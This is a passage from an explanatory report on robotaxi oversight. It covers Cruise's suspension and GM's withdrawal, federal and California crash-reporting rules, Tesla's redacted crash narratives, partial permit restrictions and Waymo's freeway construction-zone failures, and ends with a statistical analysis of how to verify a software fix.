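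At that point General Motors still intended to bring the cars back. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors in January 2024 that Cruise's "foundational technology is sound", according to Smart Cities Dive, though she promised to invest more slowly. By November Cruise had resumed testing with safety drivers in three US cities and planned to offer its cars through Uber's app the following year. Claims Journal also reports that in the same period Cruise dropped the Origin, a purpose-built vehicle without human controls, and recalled about 1,200 robotaxis because they braked too hard.

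On 10 December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work (press release, GM, 2024). The California State Assembly's paper wrongly dates the announcement to October. Mathews (2024) wrote the next day that the news was a surprise, because executives had been saying for more than a year that the robotaxis would soon be back. Cruise's engineers were to join General Motors and work on driver assistance and, eventually, self-driving cars for private owners.

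### The fines were the smallest cost

Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023. Its three penalties for incomplete reporting totaled about $2.1 million, or roughly seven hours of that year's losses. Most of the larger figures below come from GM's annual report.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three penalties for incomplete reporting | $2.1 million |
| Reported settlement with the injured pedestrian | At least $8 million |
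| Charge for halting work on the Origin, June 2024 | $0.6 billion |
| Charge for ending the robotaxi work, December 2024 | $0.5 billion |
| Cruise's adjusted loss in 2022, before the crash | $1.9 billion |
| Cruise's adjusted loss in 2023 | $2.7 billion |
| Cruise's adjusted loss in 2024 | $1.7 billion |
| General Motors' total investment | More than $10 billion |

Cruise would have lost money even with its permits intact, so the table's total doesn't measure what the suspension cost. Its annual loss fell after the suspension because it was doing less. General Motors mainly gave up the chance of a future business. In June 2023 Barra had repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023). That was an extravagant hope for a company whose revenue was $102 million in 2022. Most of that revenue wasn't fares, since General Motors' accounts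 reclassify it as interest and other non-operating income.

Still, a company that spends more than $2 million a day has little reason to fear a $2 million fine when deciding whether to be candid with a regulator, and the threat to its permit matters far more.

### How much did the suspension cause?

The departures are the clearest consequence of Cruise's conduct. Cruise dismissed its heads of legal and government affairs, which it would have had no obvious reason to do if it had seen only an engineering failure. Quinn Emanuel's report, as Cruise summarised it, called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" by senior leaders who did not understand how a regulated business should deal with its regulators. Koopman agrees that Cruise's reluctance to admit what had happened made the damage to the company much worse, but argues that the car also had serious technical shortcomings.

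The DMV might have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had been candid, because it had a separate safety ground for doing so. NHTSA was also already investigating Cruise because of two crash reports and two public reports of cars moving too close to people in crosswalks. But candour would probably have made the suspension much shorter. Cruise had a fix within five weeks, and the DMV would have had less reason to distrust the test results supporting it. After the October briefings, Cruise had to show that its evidence could be trusted as well as fix the car.

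The closure is harder to attribute to the suspension. When GM announced it, the company cited the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive" market, and mentioned neither the crash nor the suspension. There is good evidence for this explanation, though a company would naturally prefer it. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in 2022, before the crash and the suspension. Ford and Volkswagen had also backed away from large robotaxi investments, though neither had lost a permit. Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief, said on the day of the announcement that the company had spent a year talking to potential outside investors and found no acceptable deal, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. He expected the restructuring to cut annual spending of about $2 billion by more than half.

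General Motors could have afforded to keep funding Cruise. In 2024 it spent about $7.1 billion buying back its own shares, more than four times Cruise's loss that year. It stopped because it decided the money would earn more elsewhere, and the suspension had made Cruise a worse investment. The suspension delayed revenue while most of the costs continued. It also kept Cruise off the road while Waymo moved into new cities, so some of the competition that General Motors cited resulted from Cruise's absence. Outside investors can't have found it attractive to buy into a company with no driverless service and a criminal investigation under way.

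The timing makes it less likely that the legal trouble was the immediate cause of General Motors' withdrawal. The company kept funding Cruise through the worst of that trouble and withdrew a month after Cruise settled the criminal case. The Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation was still open, but the way back to driverless service was probably clearer than at any point since the crash.

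On this evidence, the suspension directly caused the halt in California and set off the national pause, the dismissals and much of the cutbacks. It also made the closure more likely and probably brought it forward. It is much less certain whether General Motors would have paid for many more years of losses without the suspension, since many other carmakers were unwilling to do so.

### Uber and Pony.ai

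Arizona suspended Uber's testing in March 2018 after one of the company's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but issues no permits, found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of safety drivers.

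Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh about nine months after Herzberg's death, with two employees in each car. It sold the self-driving unit at the end of 2020. Mathews writes that Uber never regained trust after the crash, but also that it sold the unit while trying to become profitable. The causes at Cruise were mixed in much the same way, and Uber's sale doesn't make it any clearer how much each one mattered.

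Pony.ai's crash in October 2021 was far less serious, but the company lost its driverless testing permit. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function could flag a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The software then shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

In May 2022, according to news reports from that month, the DMV then revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers because the company had failed to monitor their driving records, and some had traffic violations. Pony.ai was allowed to test with safety drivers again by the end of the year. The Assembly's account gives a less plausible order, in which the DMV reinstated the company in late 2022, suspended it again, and reinstated it once more at the end of that year.

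Pony.ai recovered from a revocation within months, while Cruise never recovered from a suspension, which is formally the milder sanction. Pony.ai had an easier case to make because its crash injured nobody, its engineers had traced the fault to one function in three cars, and it could fix its failure to check driving records by starting to check them. It was also asking only for supervised testing. Cruise resumed supervised testing too, in other states, and the DMV had never taken away its permit for supervised testing in California. Neither company regained permission to operate driverless cars in the state.

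Returning to driverless service takes much longer, and someone has to fund the company in the meantime. A regulator can publish the conditions for reinstatement, as the DMV did for Cruise, but it can't make the owner keep funding the company until it meets them. This is one reason to expect suspensions to do more harm than their terms suggest, especially to a company that loses billions of dollars a year and depends on one parent company.

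### Fear rose before the crash

AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks drivers how they would feel about riding in a self-driving car.

| Survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 63% | Before Uber's fatal crash |
| 2019 | 71% | After Uber's fatal crash |
| 2022 | 55% | Before the Cruise crash |
| 2023 | 68% | Before the Cruise crash |
| 2024 | 66% | After the Cruise crash and suspension |
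| 2025 | About 60% | After General Motors' withdrawal |

The earlier figures come from Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, and the figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports the 2025 result.

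These surveys show no sign that the Cruise crash damaged national opinion. Fear of self-driving cars rose by 13 points in the year before the crash and was two points lower in the first survey after it, a change small enough to be sampling noise. The crash may still have had an effect, since fear might otherwise have fallen further. There was also little trust left to lose, as about nine in ten drivers were already afraid or unsure in 2023. That proportion was the same in 2024. The share who would trust a self-driving car then rose from 9% to 13% in 2025.

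AAA attributed the higher fear after 2017 to high-profile accidents, and the Uber crash that killed Herzberg is an obvious candidate. But fear rose even more between 2022 and 2023 without a death as prominent as hers, so AAA's figures can't isolate the effect of a single crash.

The AAA survey also cannot show whether people distrusted Cruise or driverless cars in general, because AAA asks about self-driving vehicles without naming a company. Separating the two would require surveying people about Cruise and Waymo by name, before and after October 2023, preferably both in San Francisco and in cities with no robotaxis.

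Most people who answer these questions have never been in a driverless car. A survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center at the University of Texas found that those who had ridden in one were roughly three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone, and that experience predicted comfort better than any other factor in the survey. Some of this must be self-selection, because nervous people are less likely to book robotaxis. It seems likely that riding also reassures people, but a single survey can't show how much.

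### Officials distrusted both companies, and riders kept coming

San Francisco's government had objected to both Cruise and Waymo well before the crash, so Cruise's conduct in October can't have created its distrust. When the DMV suspended Cruise, City Attorney David Chiu said the decision "vindicates" the city's safety concerns and again pressed the CPUC to reconsider its approval of both companies. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), Chiu also expressed support for the technology's promise. He wanted expansion to depend on measured safety and performance, so he was criticizing the state's regulation of the cars as much as the cars themselves.

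California's legislators took a similar position. Their 2024 law on dealing with driverless cars in emergencies applied to every company and, according to the Assembly's paper, grew out of the concerns of San Francisco's public safety officials. They regulated the technology when they could have banned it, which suggests they had not simply turned against it.

Reilly Brennan, an investor in transport companies, told Hull and Welch in October 2023 that in this industry successes belong to individual companies but "all failures are shared as a group". The rules that followed applied to everyone. But the DMV didn't suspend Waymo's permits when it suspended Cruise's, and Waymo kept growing, passing half a million trips a week across all its cities in 2026. Cruise's failure may have put some people off Waymo, but not enough to stop that growth.

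Many people can ride robotaxis even while fear of them is widespread, though. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, so even the 13% who told AAA in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car are about 30 million people. Waymo needs only a small fraction of them to fill its cars. The number of trips also depends on how many cars Waymo runs, where it runs them and what it charges. In San Francisco, some of Waymo's new passengers may have been former Cruise riders who still wanted a driverless taxi and could now get one only from Waymo.

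## What must robotaxi firms report, and what do the reports miss?

Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that left out the dragging. NHTSA has since relaxed the order that requires such reports, but they remain the main public source on robotaxi crashes in the United States. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and lasts until April 2028. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served, which numbered 106 in May 2026.

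### Which crashes count

A crash is reportable only if a vehicle hits another road user or property and the impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car doesn't have to hit anything. If a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi is "involved" as long as someone alleges that its braking contributed. The automated system must also have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash, so companies can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control to a human at the last moment.

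The deadline depends on how serious the crash was.

| Deadline | Crashes involving a car with an automated driving system |
|---|---|
| Five calendar days after the company learns of the crash | Someone dies or goes to hospital; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist; an airbag deploys; or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Property damage probably exceeds $1,000; or the damage is smaller, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
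| No report | Another vehicle hits the automated car, the damage is $1,000 or less, and none of the five-day outcomes follows |

For driver-assistance systems, companies report only the crashes in the first row, and towing alone doesn't count.

The five days start when the company receives any information about the crash, including a news story or an unverified complaint, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating. It must complete the whole form, including a written narrative, with whatever it knows by then. If it later learns something materially new about a five-day crash in any of nine fields, including injury severity and the narrative, it must file a full replacement report by the 15th of the next month. It doesn't have to do this for crashes in the monthly category.

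A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's penalty was about 1% of that maximum.

### What NHTSA stopped collecting in 2025

Under the earlier versions, companies had to report the worst crashes within a day, update their reports on fixed dates even if nothing had changed, and file every month even if they had no crashes. The 2025 amendment ended all three requirements. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold and usually lets one company report a crash on behalf of everyone involved.

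The longer deadline is a reasonable trade, since a company knows more after five days than after one. Dropping the empty monthly reports has a less obvious drawback. Companies used those reports to state that they had no crashes to report. Now, when a company files nothing, it may have had no crashes to report or it may have failed to report one.

NHTSA set the $1,000 threshold to filter out minor collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. Most of these probably provide little information about the software, but some happen after the robotaxi stops abruptly and unnecessarily. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to California's DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to research that the California State Assembly cites. A pattern of light bumps from behind could reveal a braking fault before anyone is hurt, but the federal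 reports now omit many of those bumps. Because of this change, a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 also isn't good evidence that the cars improved.

NHTSA has not amended the order again. In May it published *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice in which it considered fourteen public comments and left the order unchanged. By the end of July it was drafting a proposed rule to make the order a permanent regulation, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

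The reports have been useful. NHTSA says its follow-up under the amended order prompted seven recalls by July 2026 and contributed to seven formal investigations.

The industry's most common objection is the burden of reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, questioned NHTSA's estimate of that burden and asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days. NHTSA expects each report to take two hours and the whole industry to spend 19,208 hours a year, which is about ten full-time jobs across 110 companies.

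Even that figure looks too high, because NHTSA assumes 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems but received reports of only 517 between mid-June and the end of 2025, a pace of about 950 a year. Growing fleets may close some of the gap. Serious crashes will also take far longer than two hours each to report properly, but the effort is easiest to justify for those crashes.

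### Tesla's blacked-out narratives

NHTSA publishes the reports on its website every month, after removing personal details and anything the company claims as confidential business information. Companies can make that claim for only three fields: the automation software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA tells them to mark only the words that need protection, and it can reject a claim. But it withholds the marked text until it rejects the claim, so a company that claims too much still keeps some information from the public.

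Tesla used this option more than any other operator. It began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, and for most of the following year it was the only operator of automated driving systems to withhold every crash narrative in full, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026.

The electric vehicle news site Electrek concluded that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes, but found some concerning. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote driver was controlling the car in at least two of the crashes. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers. Without the narratives, an outsider could easily have attributed these two crashes to the software.

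Firms can legitimately withhold some technical details as trade secrets, because a crash narrative might reveal how a sensor works or why the software chose a particular manoeuvre. But Tesla's competitors described their crashes publicly, and Tesla eventually did too, so it is hard to believe that every word needed protection.

NHTSA always had the full narratives, so the redactions did not stop it from investigating, but they limited what others could learn from the reports. NHTSA says that federal law bars it from giving confidential material even to state governments, so a state deciding on a permit can't rely on NHTSA for it. Researchers also need the narratives, as the IIHS team did to judge which robotaxi crashes a reasonable person would report to the police.

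The dispute over the 17 narratives has ended, but Tesla can still claim confidentiality for future narratives because NHTSA kept all three exceptions. In March, Tesla separately asked NHTSA to keep confidential the marked material in its follow-up answers about eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

### What a crash report leaves out

The federal order doesn't require companies to report how many miles they drive, so crash counts alone can't be used to rank companies by crash rate. If one company has 500 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 10 crashes in 100,000 miles, the first has 50 times as many crashes but a tenth of the crash rate.

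NHTSA replies that it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That fairly describes the agency's own needs, but the public uses the data for comparisons anyway. Robotaxi companies already know their mileage, and reporting it each month would take very little extra work. Without a requirement, a company that publishes its mileage invites scrutiny that competitors can avoid by withholding theirs.

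A company that candidly reports every doubtful scrape can also look more dangerous than one that reports only what the police already know about. NHTSA limits this by defining a crash broadly and requiring companies to report even unverified allegations, which leaves less room for judgement. It also compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints.

Commenters also asked for independent verification, which NHTSA rejected because it would add cost and delay the first report. Those are reasons not to require verification before a company reports a crash, but they don't explain why NHTSA couldn't audit a sample of reports afterwards. Consumer Reports said in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the 2025 amendment did not meaningfully address underreporting.

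Many failures are never reported because they involve no impact. A robotaxi can run a red light, drive into a construction zone or block a fire engine without hitting anything. A passenger hurt by hard braking may not appear in the data either, because no vehicle hit another road user or property. NHTSA can still investigate such incidents, but it has to hear about them some other way.

In July 2026 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, told developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews. It warned that any car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The federal order still does not give the department a count of these obstructions.

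NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden. Its case is stronger here than on mileage, because a near miss is hard to define. A car that stops a metre from a child may have driven badly or very well. If each company decided which events were close enough to report, the totals would mostly reflect those decisions. Any workable rule needs a threshold that a computer can apply to the car's data, and California has now adopted one for hard braking.

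### California's replacement for disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing in California had to report each *disengagement*, meaning any time the automated system failed or someone had to switch it off for safety. They also reported their test mileage, and journalists often ranked the companies by the ratio of the two.

The count was a poor measure of safety. A cautious safety driver takes over early and often, which makes the software look worse. A company could improve its figure by driving more of its miles on easy roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous. A total software failure on a freeway also counted the same as a precautionary takeover near a badly parked van.

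The reports also covered less and less of the driving that mattered. Companies didn't have to file them for cars operating under a deployment permit, so Waymo's commercial service was exempt. The California DMV (2026) reported that test fleets drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, but nearly half of those miles were in driverless cars, which have no safety driver to take over.

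The April 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports and replaced them with more specific data. The definitions below come from the California State Assembly.

| What companies report | Definition or threshold | Which permits |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilizations | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs retrieval or a human to drive it, at the scene or remotely | Testing and deployment |
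| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably and a test driver takes over in response | Testing and deployment, where a human is the fallback |
| Hard braking | The car slows at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles | Total distance driven | Testing and deployment |
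| Crashes | Reports in the federal format | Testing and deployment |

The immobilization reports are the biggest improvement, because they give California's regulators a count of stuck cars, which they lacked in 2023. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck and what they tried before a human moved it. They must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. With these reports and the mileage reports, the DMV will be able to calculate how often cars get stuck per mile driven.

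However, the definition has much the same gap as the companies' own counts had in 2023. It leaves out a car that blocks a fire engine and then drives away on a remote assistant's advice, because nobody retrieved or drove the car. A better rule would count any stop that delays an emergency vehicle, no matter how the car gets moving again.

San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, also wanted evidence that companies meet the new requirement to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. It asked the DMV to collect monthly figures on how many calls reached a remote assistant within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and noted that the draft rules did not provide for this.

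The threshold for hard braking is a deceleration of roughly half the acceleration of gravity and a loss of nearly 7 mph. Companies can extract such events automatically, and they must report what kind of object the car was reacting to, which helps distinguish a sensible emergency stop from a reaction to a plastic bag. But the rule excludes roads with speed limits below 35 mph, so the new data will miss many of the slow city streets where robotaxis often crash. It also excludes cars driving under deployment permits, even though a braking fault in those cars would affect the most people.

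Abolishing disengagement reports may also lose some useful information. Suppose every component is working, but the software misjudges a cyclist and the safety driver intervenes in time. This is arguably a bad decision rather than a malfunction, so a company might not report it as a system failure. The old reports would have included it, buried among many less important takeovers.

Covington notes that California's new crash reports partly duplicate the federal ones. This is a weak objection to the crash reports, because California accepts the federal format and a company can submit much the same document to both governments. The state requirement is also a safeguard, because companies must keep reporting to the DMV even if the federal government abolishes its order.

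The other California reports have no close federal equivalent, so companies have to collect new data for them. NHTSA says it wants to replace an "onerous patchwork" of state rules with consistent federal ones, but that goal is harder to defend because its own order doesn't cover blocked streets.

### Police notices

All of these reports come from the companies, but a police officer issues California's new *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The notice lets police act on moving violations by driverless cars, which San Francisco's officers could not do in 2023.

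Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, the date in Assembly Bill 1777, the 2024 law that created the notices. *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a client note from the law firm Sidley, gives the same date. The Assembly's background paper mistakenly gives 1 January.

An officer who sees an alleged traffic violation writes a notice recording what happened, the time and place, the licence plate and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer believes the driving could have injured someone, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV can then request video and detailed data on the car's speed, braking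 and steering.

The notices give the DMV information about dangerous driving that caused no crash, from officers with no commercial interest in the result. They can't provide a reliable violation rate, because their number depends on how many officers are watching and how readily they write notices. A company in a heavily policed city centre will collect more than one in a quiet suburb. The notices are most useful for showing the DMV which incidents to examine, and several for the same manoeuvre would be good evidence of a fault in the software the fleet shares.

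### Britain's offence of withholding safety information

American prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against falsifying records in federal investigations. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a specific offence for a company responsible for self-driving vehicles to give the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold safety information it has a duty to provide. A more serious offence applies when a related incident kills or seriously injures someone.

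Unlike with the charge against Cruise, prosecutors don't have to prove that the company intended to obstruct an investigation. The company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, which would be difficult if it had left an important report to an unsupervised paralegal. It must also nominate a person responsible for the information it supplies, who can be prosecuted too.

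The threat of prosecution may make companies send every answer through lawyers and volunteer as little as possible. The Act reduces this risk by punishing omissions as well as false statements. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong and reduce future risks, without assigning blame or liability. They will have legal powers to obtain evidence, so they won't need to rely on the company's account. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board does similar work, but it covers every form of transport and investigates only a small share of road crashes.

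In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. The Act's offences and inspectors therefore have no track record yet.

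## Can a regulator restrict a fleet without shutting it down?

Since 28 April 2026, California's DMV has been able to take away only part of a company's permission to drive. In 2023, it could only ask Cruise to halve its fleet. The department used the new power in November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets.

A regulator can restrict a fleet without shutting it down. Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder. Waymo recalled its cars in June to stop them driving into freeway construction zones, but in November three of them drove into another one.

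### Permits in a fixed order

A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Cars and other light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each stage. According to Covington, heavy trucks must complete a million miles across both stages, including 200,000 in California.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted rules for the deployment permit, requires test miles from "throughout the intended operational design domain". A company therefore can't do all its testing on quiet suburban streets and then deploy downtown. But the rules set no minimum for each type of road, so a company could in principle qualify for freeways after driving on them very little.

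Since 50,000 miles can't show that a car drives as well as a person, much depends on the safety case. It has to cover five subjects:

- functional safety, or what happens when a component fails
- the safety of the intended function, or whether the car can do something dangerous when nothing is broken, such as misreading a row of cones
- the safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which includes the people and procedures around the car

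Covington counts 14 more specific areas that a company must address. A company that thinks one of them doesn't apply has to explain why. Some commenters objected that this goes further than the industry's own definitions of a safety case, including the one in the engineering standard UL 4600, but the DMV kept its version.

Companies submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case and a description of the evidence, so DMV staff may start without seeing the full safety case or the underlying evidence. They can ask for more and bring in outside experts under confidentiality agreements. A company that ignores a request for information can lose its permit. The rules give the DMV enough power to examine the evidence properly, but they can't ensure that its staff ask the right questions.

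A company with a deployment permit needs new approval before making any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, a new vehicle model, different days or hours, or the removal of a condition such as a ban on driving in certain weather. For a light vehicle, each application requires an updated safety case, 25,000 test miles and a $3,275 fee.

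New driving software isn't on the list, so a company can change how its cars respond to cones and install the new version on every car without asking the DMV, as long as the cars stay within their approved domain. But it would need 25,000 test miles before it could start running the same cars on Sundays.

Exempting software updates from approval makes sense because companies release them often, and waiting for approval would delay safety fixes as well as new features. The rules even require companies to promise any updates needed to improve safety. But the exemption means that the safety case the DMV reviewed may describe software the cars no longer run.

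### What the DMV can restrict, and how a company gets it lifted

The DMV can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the area, exclude a type of road or weather, cut operating hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. It can also combine these measures. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard".

A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so the department in effect reviews its own decision.

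Each measure suits a different kind of fault. Excluding freeways works if the dangerous behaviour happens on freeways. It would have done little about the software fault that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian, because that fault could have occurred on any street at any hour. A smaller fleet would have made another dragging less likely in any given month, but only a person in the car could have stopped the car from dragging someone.

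The DMV can also immediately suspend cars whose automated driving system is under an open federal recall. This lets it act quickly on a known defect, but could make companies more reluctant to declare one. Under the rules, the DMV "may" suspend the cars but doesn't have to, so it can avoid punishing candour by not suspending them when the company has already stopped the dangerous driving.

To get a restriction lifted, a company submits data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies. Once the DMV is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. The rules don't set a test, a minimum mileage or a deadline for this decision. A company must drive 25,000 test miles to add freeways to its permit for the first time. If it wants them back after a failure, the DMV can demand more miles than that, but it could also accept far fewer.

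Covington mainly objects to the DMV's discretion. The DMV can refuse, withdraw or restrict a deployment permit because of an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. It also decides whether an application for a testing permit is "sufficient". Two companies with similar evidence could get different decisions, and neither could easily predict its own.

A single number could miss some dangers. If California had defined unreasonable risk as an injury rate above that of human drivers, Waymo would probably have passed the test in November, because its cars had driven into work zones without a reported injury. A general standard has to cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, so it will probably stay vague. The DMV can be much more precise once it has restricted a company for a particular failure, because it then knows which situation to measure. It could publish how many encounters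 with that situation it requires, who will count them, and how many errors it will accept.

The rules may not last in their present form. According to Covington, the California Teamsters union has vowed to challenge them in court, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

### Waymo's freeway failures

Waymo's cars had driven on California's highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Freeways have no crossings and few pedestrians, which makes much of the driving simpler. A construction zone removes that advantage because the lanes no longer match the map and people work on foot a few feet from fast traffic.

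| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo or the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Entered planned closures in Phoenix six times, after driving past signs that the ramp was closed | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
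| June | Some cars returned to freeways from 25 June | Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
| Late July | Public freeway rides resumed | Waymo started with Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame | No public action that day |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco | No public action that day |
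| 11 November | Driverless freeway driving stopped | The DMV restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits, and Waymo paused public freeway rides nationwide |

The details for April to June come from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The filing shows that Waymo had already tried another fix in April, although people usually describe the November incidents as the failure of a single fix. The April measures were operational and addressed planned highway closures. In May the cars failed differently, steering between cones because the software either gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards or didn't recognise the construction zone at all.

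*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote the next day that his car had "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. This is one frightened rider's account, though the part about cones fits Waymo's own description.

Waymo's safety board considered the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in these zones and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, and some cars were back on freeways nine days later, before the whole fleet had it.

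No federal official had to approve the fix. NHTSA asked for eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones in its letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received a remedy. Every driverless Waymo had received the fix by 29 June, so the recall was a complete success by that measure.

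The DMV's role before November is less clear. After the November order, a department spokesman referred to a "prior restriction" following the incidents of 18 May, without saying who had imposed it. Waymo attributed the May restriction to its own field safety committee and told Quartz (2026) that it had acted voluntarily. Most likely, Waymo decided for itself both to stop and to return. If the DMV did impose the restriction, it must have been satisfied in the summer that the fix worked, and it shares responsibility for the mistake.

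A company can start a voluntary pause within a day, faster than a regulator could investigate, but it also chooses when the pause ends. In May the DMV could have let Waymo stop voluntarily and still issued a formal restriction, so that Waymo would have needed the DMV's agreement to resume.

The 6 November incident involved a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back traffic to clear the road ahead. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. There was no work zone, so better cone detection would not have helped.

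The DMV's order bars Waymo from deployment and driverless testing on freeways but still lets it test there with a person at the wheel. This returns Waymo to the first of the three permit stages, but only on freeways. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company is continuing those tests. Waymo's national pause on driverless freeway rides also covers Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order does not apply.

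Before driverless freeway service can resume, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their domain. The DMV has given no timetable, and no return had been reported by early December.

### Could anyone have known in July that the fix worked?

Waymo didn't publish test results with the recall, or the standard the new software had to meet. It may have had good evidence internally, but outsiders could only have known that Waymo had changed the software and believed the change was sufficient.

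To show with 95% confidence that the cars would enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed work zones they encountered, the DMV would have needed them to pass about 30,000 without an error, by the 3/*n* rule. If the fleet met 300 a day, a figure used here only for illustration, that would have taken 100 days. Waymo's public freeway rides had been back for about 14 weeks, or 98 days, when the three cars entered the closure on US 101. A few weeks of driving without an error in June and July could not have established such a low error rate unless the cars were meeting closures extremely often.

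A limit of one in 10,000 may not be strict enough, either. At 300 encounters a day, it would still allow an incursion about every 33 days, and a fleet ten times larger would have one every three or four days. The acceptable rate per encounter has to fall as the fleet grows, or workers will face a car in their closed lane more often.

A strict test can also hold back good software. A fleet whose true error rate was exactly one in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 285,000, or 28 times better than the standard. The DMV could make the test fairer by permitting one error, but it would then need about 47,000 encounters to support the same conclusion.

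These calculations assume that encounters are independent, which is clearly wrong for cars that share software. Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, and the three cars in November entered the same closure.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of clustering. If the cars pass each closure *m* times, the *n* encounters are worth roughly

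*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Here *ρ* measures how similar the results at a single closure are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if every car does the same thing. Take 30,000 encounters made up of 100 passes at each of 300 closures, and let *ρ* be 0.5. They are worth only about 600 independent encounters, which would rule out an error rate above one in 200 rather than one in 10,000.

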